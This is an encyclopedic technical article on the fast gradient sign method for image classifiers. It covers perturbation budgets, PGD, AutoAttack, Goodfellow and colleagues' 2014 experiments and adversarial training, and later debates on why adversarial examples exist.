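# The fast gradient sign method and single-step gradient attacks

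## Input gradients, perturbation budgets and measures of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, altering a photograph too faintly for a person to notice makes a network mislabel it, often with high confidence. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), makes such images with a single gradient computation. It is the simplest of the single-step gradient attacks. Researchers use these attacks to test models and, because they need little computation, to produce altered images for training more resistant models.

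### The classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixels to probabilities. The input x is a list of numbers, one per pixel or three per pixel for color, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A neural network with weights θ turns this list into a raw score z_k for each class k (the scores go by the name of logits), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

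p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

Most of the experiments use three sets of labeled images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in grayscale (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels in color, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The standard version of ImageNet comes from the field's annual recognition challenge and has 1,000 classes of photographs collected from Flickr and other search engines. Its 2012 edition has 1,431,167 annotated images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

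The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose true class is y:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y

If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backward through the layers, can differentiate this loss with respect to either the weights or the pixels. The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, and a training algorithm uses it to lower the loss. The gradient with respect to the pixels, or input gradient, is computed with the weights held constant and has one entry per pixel value (3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image). If the entry for some pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues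 (2018) present an attack as nearly the same exercise as training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it.

Written out, the input gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

A step along this gradient lowers the score of the true class and raises the scores of the other classes, with the largest increases for the most likely ones. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, however, 1 − p_y and all the other p_i are close to zero, and numerical rounding can make the whole gradient exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every entry of the input gradient was zero for a published CIFAR-10 defense, so an attack of 100 gradient steps made no progress. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which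 does not change the predictions, restored the gradient and let the attack work.

### How large a change may be

Fooling a classifier by replacing the whole image would show nothing about its robustness, so experiments limit the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original. Size is usually measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm, max |δ_i|, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm, √(Σ δ_i²), is the Euclidean length of δ. The limit on the norm is called the perturbation budget, ε.

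Digital images commonly store each pixel value as one of 256 brightness levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range, and researchers give ε in that unit. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same budget is ε = 8.

The L-infinity and L2 norms permit different attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74. The usual L2 budget for that dataset is 0.5, which allows a change of only 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly. But an L2 attack can also change a single value by half its range, which an L-infinity budget of 8/255 does not allow.

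Researchers set perturbation budgets by convention. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe in *RobustBench* (2020), uses 8/255 for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Experiments on MNIST allow far more, typically 0.25 or 0.3 of the pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this by noting that each MNIST pixel is more or less "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the digits. Budgets have an upper limit because above 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform gray square, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

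These budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label never changes, and Croce and colleagues grant that resisting perturbations within them is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at 8/255 even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images, and that gradient-based attacks seem to become even easier to detect as resolution increases. That is a good reason not to use a CIFAR-10 score to predict how a deployed system will perform, though it matters less when comparing two training methods under the same budget.

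### Attack as a maximum, training as a minimum

With a budget fixed, the attacker's task is to find the δ within it that makes the loss largest. The defender wants weights for which even that largest loss is small. Mądry and colleagues put the two together in one formula, which has become the standard statement of adversarial training:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model on the attacked images. In practice, the algorithm holds the weights fixed while it computes a perturbation for each image in a batch, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. It computes the next batch's perturbations using the updated weights.

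For suitably smooth functions, Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies treating the perturbation as fixed while updating the weights, even though the best attack depends on those weights. Under the theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case point. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because common layers are not differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore also relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

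If the inner maximum is small for an image, no attack within the budget can succeed against it. A small approximate maximum does not guarantee this, and a better approximation takes more computation. Each step of an attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a seven-step attack makes a weight update take about eight times as much computation as in normal training, while a one-step attack only doubles it.

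The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed region:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)), x − ε, x + ε )

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the altered image after t steps, and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so each pixel value with a nonzero entry moves up or down by exactly α. Clipping then keeps every value within ε of the original, and implementations also keep pixels inside their valid range. The attack increases the loss, but it is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. For training, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget and used seven steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, and 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3.

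To test whether PGD maximizes the loss well enough, Madry et al. restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. Madry et al. therefore conjectured that an attacker with access only to gradients would not do much better. The conjecture has held up as a rough guide for models trained with PGD. It has not held up as a rule for testing arbitrary defenses, partly because of the vanished gradients that Croce and Hein found and partly because the strength of the attack depends heavily on its fixed step size.

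### Measuring what survives

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly when nobody has touched them. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that number exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run an attack and count the images it fails to flip. Since the attack may have missed something, the count is an upper bound on the true figure. (Certification methods prove lower bounds, which often fall far below the truth.)

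A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the budget fixed at 8/255, its accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

Those were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the target's weights and computes its input gradient directly. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and then gives the altered image to the target. The same network kept 64.2% accuracy against seven-step PGD from an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0%, barely less than with no attack, against PGD from a copy trained only on clean images. White-box attacks normally do more damage than transferred ones. When a transferred attack does more, the most likely explanation is that the target's gradients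 are misleading.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that people testing their own defenses would not choose the attacks themselves. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one of them using a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

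When they ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than published for all but two, and more than 10% lower for 13. This is a reason for some suspicion of self-reported robustness from before 2020, especially where the only attack was FGSM or a few steps of PGD.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the results of the 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 on the RobustBench leaderboard at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their mean accuracy was 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.28%. The best classifier without adversarial training gets 99.5% of clean images right, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on clean images.

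### Before the fast method: 2013 and early 2014

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Biggio and Roli, traces the study of such attacks to work on spam filters between 2004 and 2006, before the interest in deep networks. Those filters were linear and gave each word a weight, so a spammer could get through by obscuring the words that counted most against the message or adding words that counted in its favor. The gradient shows which features to change even in nonlinear classifiers, which some researchers had hoped would be safer because those features were hard to see.

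*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) turned this into a general attack. Its algorithm follows the gradient of the classifier's decision function downhill in small steps and projects the result back whenever it goes beyond a maximum distance from the original, which is already close to PGD. On MNIST, the attack made a linear classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. A more serious target was software that detects malicious PDF files, where adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector. An attacker who did not know the detector's weights and had to train a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse. Neural networks were harder to evade with the plain version of the attack, because their decision function was nearly flat in places and the gradient gave no direction. Adding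 a term that made files more similar to legitimate ones solved this problem.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues came to the same phenomenon from another side in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They were trying to understand what deep networks learn, and they asked for the smallest perturbation r that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with all pixels of x + r between 0 and 1

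Here f(x) is the class that the network predicts. The exact problem is very hard, so they solved a relaxed version, minimizing c·‖r‖ + L(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses a series of gradients to estimate the curvature of the function. The constant c sets how heavily large perturbations are penalized. As Carlini and Wagner explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a search over c then finds the value that gives the closest adversarial image. Producing one altered image therefore takes a new optimization for each value of c, and each optimization requires many gradients.

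Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, had classified correctly, so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels. On MNIST, distortions of about 0.06 reduced networks' accuracy to 0%, while random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. The perturbations also transferred between networks. When scaled up to 0.1, those computed for one network caused a 43% error rate on another trained on a separate half of the data, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

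They also trained a small MNIST network on such images, using a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error on clean digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, two standard ways to curb overfitting. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as the images. Nobody took the method much further at the time. Goodfellow and colleagues, who included two of its inventors, said extensive experiments were difficult because each round of training required a computationally demanding constrained optimization.

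## The derivation of the fast gradient sign method, 2014

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 needed many gradients for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only one because they assumed that the loss is nearly linear in the pixels within a small perturbation budget. An L-infinity budget confines the altered image to a box around the original. A linear function over a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of its slopes identify which corner.

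### From the loss to the sign of the gradient

Let g be the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) at the original image, with one entry for each of the d pixel values. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss at a nearby image:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker's problem is now to maximize

g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

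Because the L-infinity norm limits each pixel value separately, this splits into d small problems. If g_i is positive, the best choice for δ_i is +ε. If g_i is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the pixel value contributes ε|g_i| to the sum. If g_i is zero, the choice makes no difference to the sum, and by convention sign(0) = 0, so that value stays put. Putting the entries back together gives the attack:

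x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Substituting this δ into the linear term gives the predicted increase in loss:

g·δ = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

The loss should rise by ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This linear estimate leaves out curvature, so it becomes less reliable as ε grows.

The fast gradient sign method is the same as PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image. Multiplying the gradient g by any positive number leaves the perturbation unchanged, so even a very small gradient produces a full-sized step, unless its entries have been rounded to zero.

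### The same argument for other norms

With an L2 budget the pixel values share one allowance, so they can no longer be treated separately. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer instead:

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂

Both sides are equal only when δ points in the same direction as g and uses the whole budget:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Under an L2 constraint, the predicted increase in the loss is ε‖g‖₂. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived a formula that solves the problem for every Lp norm. The sign method and the normalized gradient are special cases. Another is the L1 constraint, which limits the total size of the changes. The best attack then puts the entire change on the pixel value with the steepest gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks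 and Input Dimension*, state that, to first order, an attack of size ε in the Lp norm raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose an image has three pixel values and g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.01). FGSM with ε = 0.1 uses δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which should raise the loss by 0.071. An L2 attack with the same L2 norm, 0.173, uses roughly δ = (0.161, −0.064, 0.003) and should raise the loss by 0.093. The L2 attack raises the loss more because it barely changes the third value, which has little effect on the loss, while FGSM changes that value as much as the first. However, the L2 attack changes the first value by more than the L-infinity budget allows.

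Researchers often compare L2 attacks with FGSM by setting the L2 budget to the length of a full FGSM step. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) does this with an L2 budget of ε√d, and uses an L1 budget of εd. This makes the typical change per value equal, but the L2 attacker is still less constrained, because an L2 ball of radius ε√d contains the whole L-infinity box available to the FGSM attacker, as well as perturbations outside it.

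### How small changes add up

The derivation is exact for a single linear score. Suppose a classifier computes w·x + b and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result. It has 1,000 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, and gives an image a score of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, moving one pixel value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Moving all 1,000 this way lowers the score by 1.0, to −0.5, which changes the predicted class.

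If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, each one still moves the score by 0.001, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03. Bringing the score down to zero would take a shift of about 16 standard deviations. The two perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms and would look much alike to a person.

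For n weights of average size m, the aligned shift is εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the effect can grow linearly with the number of inputs while the largest change to any pixel stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the size of the weights also depends on n. Standard initialization makes a neuron's weights proportional to 1/√n to keep its output at a steady scale. If the classifier above had 4,000 inputs, its weights would be about 0.005, and the aligned shift would be 2.0 instead of 4.0. The random shift would still be about 0.03. Vulnerability therefore grows with √n, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for a wide class of deep networks at initialization. Researchers dispute whether this effect is the main reason that trained deep networks have adversarial examples.

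### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability. With labels y of +1 or −1, and writing σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the logistic function, the model gives class +1 the probability σ(w·x + b). Its cross-entropy loss is

L = ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z)

The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin: positive when the model is right, and larger when it is more confident. Differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels gives

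∇ₓL = −r·y·w, where r = σ(−y(w·x + b))

Here r is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. It is always positive, so it drops out of the sign, and FGSM becomes

x_adv = x − ε·y·sign(w)

Since w·sign(w) = ‖w‖₁, the margin falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁, which is as much as any perturbation in the box can lower it. Because the loss always rises as the margin falls, this perturbation also raises the loss as much as possible. The loss's curvature affects how much the loss rises, but not which perturbation is worst. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives the corresponding exact solution for logistic regression under any norm.

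Training on these worst cases therefore means minimizing

E_(x,y) [ ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)) ]

The formula printed in the 2014 paper omits the label from the sign of the gradient, as Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) noticed in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. As a result, it penalizes large weights for one class and rewards them for the other. The formula above is the corrected version, which Feng and Paudice (2026) also use in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*.

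L1 weight decay, an older way of keeping weights small, also involves ‖w‖₁, but adds it outside the loss:

E_(x,y) [ ζ(−y(w·x + b)) ] + λ‖w‖₁

Differentiating both expressions shows how the penalty's position affects its strength. Weight decay pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with constant strength λ. In adversarial training, each image contributes a pull of strength ε·σ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)), which is ε times the probability of the wrong class on the attacked image. With the 1,000 weights from the earlier example, ε‖w‖₁ is 1, so an image with a margin of 0.5 exerts a pull of 0.62ε, and an image with a margin of 6 exerts less than 0.01ε. Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, used large-sample statistical theory to reach a similar result, that the effective penalty scales with the average size of the model's errors. Zuo counts this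 as an advantage, but training also introduces an extra bias when positive and negative errors do not balance across the inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the fading penalty as the main advantage of adversarial training over weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights even when every margin is large. They added that the penalty might not fade if the model is too simple for its data, in which case adversarial training would worsen the underfitting. Weight decay is even more pessimistic with more than two classes, because it penalizes each class's weights as if one perturbation could align with all of them, which is usually impossible. On MNIST, a decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer of a deeper network kept training error above 5%, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well. Galloway and colleagues fairly object that this is a single result from a network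 of unreported size.

They also trained the logistic model to tell 3s from 7s and found that the penalty stayed active at ε = 0.25. Most images remained in the region where the loss is nearly a straight line and the penalty's pull on the weights is close to ε, so training kept shrinking the weights until only a few mattered. The model classified about 96% of clean images and 71% of FGSM images correctly. But setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced its accuracy to chance, while an ordinary model withstood the same change. Galloway and colleagues preferred L2 weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the weights. Starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, it produced a model that classified 96% of clean images but only 41% of FGSM images correctly, though this model held up reasonably well when only a few pixels changed.

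A result by Feng and Paudice helps to reconcile the two positions. They assume that a single plane can separate the classes even after every image is replaced by its whole box of permitted perturbations. Gradient descent with any constant step size then drives the adversarial loss to zero, so the pull of the penalty also fades to zero. This can take very long, because for any ε and any number of training steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed positive level at the end. The 3-versus-7 task at ε = 0.25 doesn't appear to satisfy the assumption, since a model trained for exactly this attack still failed on 29% of the test images.

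### The attacks of 2014

The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier that correctly labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues added an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007, equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's numerical scale. The network then labeled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The sign pattern alone looks like colored static, and the network labeled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

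One picture proves little about how often the attack works, but they also ran it on whole test sets:

| Model | Test images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with one linear layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
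| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Ensemble of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The logistic model misclassified only 1.6% of clean 3s and 7s. The preprocessing had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the CIFAR-10 budget is not comparable with today's 8/255.

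The perturbation that defeated the logistic model is the same for every 7, and its negative is used for every 3. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a person would not recognize it as related to the two digits. Galloway and colleagues attribute this to the sign function. The weights near the border of the image are close to zero, yet FGSM changes those pixels by the same ±ε as the important ones, and the resulting noise hides the pattern. When they used the size of the gradient as well as its sign, they produced a perturbation in which the average 3 was plainly visible on images of a 7. On their own model it caused an error of 58.9%, compared with 59.1% for FGSM, with less total distortion. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when they magnified L2 perturbations tenfold. A 3 closed up toward an 8, and part of a 6 vanished to leave a 5. FGSM is the strongest attack on a linear model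 when each pixel can change by at most ε, but much of its distortion falls on pixels that have little effect on the output.

The last three rows of the table show tests of other ideas about where adversarial examples come from. If models failed because they had never learned what real digits look like, a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images, should have resisted the attack, but it did not. An ensemble that averaged 12 networks trained from different random starts also failed to resist, with an error of 87.9% even when the attack targeted only one of the 12. The RBF network was the exception. Its units respond only near certain learned points, so it had almost no confidence in its many mistakes, but it was also much less accurate on ordinary images.

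Goodfellow and colleagues ran two further experiments on the direction of the step. In the first, they varied ε along the FGSM direction for one image of a 4. The maxout network's logits changed almost piecewise linearly with ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide, continuous range of values. In the second, they tested other models on adversarial images made against the maxout network. When both the maxout network and the other model erred, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and an RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. They based their claim that deep networks behave much like linear ones on these results.

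A fast gradient step could also make a network assign a class to meaningless inputs. Even without this step, a maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of random noise inputs. On CIFAR-10, one step along the gradient of a chosen class's probability made a network confidently classify a noise image as that class 75.3% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

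### The first training with FGSM

An attack that costs one extra gradient is cheap enough to repeat for every batch of a training run. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

They did not tune the equal weighting, because their first guess worked well enough.

For a small ε, a Taylor expansion gives approximately ½L + ½ε‖g‖₁ for the second term of the mixture, so the total is approximately L + (ε/2)‖g‖₁. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore describe FGSM training as an L1 penalty on the input gradient with weight ε/2. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) connects this kind of penalty with gradients in which most entries are zero, so that only a few pixels influence the output. That fits the 2014 observation that the weights of the adversarially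 trained network became much more localized and easier to interpret. Lyu and colleagues thought the L1 penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions in pixel space alike, and trained with the L2 version instead.

The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight gradient does not account for how the attack would change when the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations without this limitation, such as adding a scaled gradient or rotating the image vector slightly toward the gradient. These improved accuracy on clean images much less than sign perturbations did, perhaps because they were easier to resist. Perturbing the hidden layers as well usually did not help, since units with unbounded outputs could grow until the perturbation was negligible.

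The main aim was still better accuracy on clean digits. Adding FGSM examples to the training of a maxout network with dropout reduced its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network could not fit all the attacked training images, so Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. They also used the error on attacked validation images, instead of clean ones, to decide when to stop training. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. With it, four of five runs reached 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%. The average of 0.782% was the best published result for models that receive no information about how the pixels are arranged, although the difference from an earlier 0.79% was not statistically significant. The gain was small, a few dozen of the 10,000 test digits.

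Adversarial training had a much larger effect on error under attack, which fell from 89.4% to 17.9% for FGSM with ε = 0.25. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Images made against the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while images made against the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the original.

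Two control runs replaced the gradient with chance, and they come close to ruling out the idea that any noise of this size would have helped:

| Training of the maxout network | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 89.4% |
| Random +ε or −ε added to each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and +ε added to each pixel | 90.4% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% |

The coin-toss calculation from the linear example also applies here. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so it rarely moves an image far toward a mistake and sometimes lowers the loss. A network can fit noisy images without becoming less sensitive to changes along the gradient.

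These robustness figures, including the ones for transferred images, come from FGSM alone. Goodfellow and colleagues report no test of the trained network against L-BFGS or any multi-step attack. For logistic regression that would not have mattered, because no attack within the same perturbation limit is stronger than FGSM. For a maxout network, a better attack could raise the error above 17.9%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* stresses that FGSM was built for speed and not to find the best perturbation, and Mądry and colleagues strongly discourage relying on it for either attack or defense in their lecture notes. There was already a small warning sign in the 2014 results, where images computed from the original network fooled the trained one slightly more often than images computed from its own gradient, 19.6% against 17.9%, the reverse of what normally happens.

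## Whether linearity explains why one step works, 2014 to 2022

FGSM finds the worst perturbation for a linear model, and in 2014 it also fooled deep networks on most images. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier speculated that the high nonlinearity of deep networks allowed adversarial examples to sit in tiny pockets. These pockets would be scattered through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals, so that every image would have an adversarial example nearby but a test set would almost never contain one.

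### The 2014 claim

The linear explanation holds only if the network is close to linear over the distance that the perturbation covers, and the image has enough pixel values for changes of size ε to add up to a large change in the scores.

The design of deep networks gave reason to expect near-linearity. A ReLU, the most common unit in deep networks, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight pieces. Engineers chose such units because they are easy to train, and tuned networks with curved units to stay mostly where the curve is almost straight. If a network is nearly linear, adversarial images should also fill broad regions instead of pockets, because a long enough step works in any direction that has a positive dot product with the loss gradient. The maxout network misclassified its 4 over a wide, unbroken range of ε, which fits this prediction.

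Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks could in principle resist the attack, because a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function, including one that stays flat around every training image. A linear model can't represent such a function. They thought deep networks were vulnerable in practice because models that are easy to optimize are also easy to perturb. They tried a range of models with quadratic units, and every one that resisted the attack had a high error on its training data. They also granted that linearity did not explain all the mistakes that different models share.

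### Dimension is not enough

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the part of the argument about dimension. The shift from an aligned perturbation grows with the number of inputs n, but the linear score w·x grows at the same rate if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the ratio between the two stays constant.

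They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST, at 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200. For each size, they trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as it can. Both models had an error of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have more than 50 times as many pixels.

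The objection holds when weights and pixels tend to match, as they do after training on digits, because the score then grows in proportion to n. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the products of weights and pixels mostly cancel, and the score grows only in proportion to √n. Dimension does matter in that case, as in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result for networks before training.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Moving an image along the gradient to the boundary turns its right half gray, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. So linear behavior in many dimensions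 is not enough to produce adversarial examples, at least if they must be images that people still see as the original class.

Their own explanation relies on the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the classes well and still tilt along a direction in which the data barely vary. The tilt hardly affects accuracy, because few real images lie far along that direction, but it brings the boundary close to all the real images.

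The effect can be calculated for data with a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. If the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the class of only 0.2% of the images. But it shrinks the typical distance from an image to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

In their experiments, weak regularization (a small penalty on large weights) let the boundary tilt to fit chance patterns in the training data, so they attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, a 2019 follow-up, conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

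This is a good objection to the claim that linearity and dimension always suffice, but a much weaker one to the claim that deep networks are nearly linear around an image, because a tilted flat boundary is linear and a single gradient step crosses it.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, disagreed that overfitting was to blame. They call any function f from images to numbers a feature. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

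E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min_δ y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

In ordinary training, a classifier learns any feature that helps it predict the label, whether or not the feature is robust. On this view, the classifier is vulnerable because it relies on patterns that predict the label in new images, even though a small perturbation can reverse them.

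In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong to people. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class and used 100 small gradient steps, with the total change limited to an L2 norm of 0.5, to make a standard network assign the image to that class. They then relabeled the image with the target class, so a picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation might be labeled "cat". When the targets were random, a new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labeled test images, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

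A stricter version of the experiment gave every image in a class the same wrong target, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently choose the wrong class. Accuracy on real images was still 43.7%. If the perturbations had depended only on accidents of one network's training, another network could not have learned from them to classify real images.

They also ran the reverse experiment, using an adversarially trained network to build a training set that kept mainly the features this network used. Ordinary training on that set gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.85% accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, compared with 0% under the same attack for ordinary training on the original data.

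These results are strong evidence that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples, but they do not exclude other causes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed to avoid such features. A new model could not learn to classify from those examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

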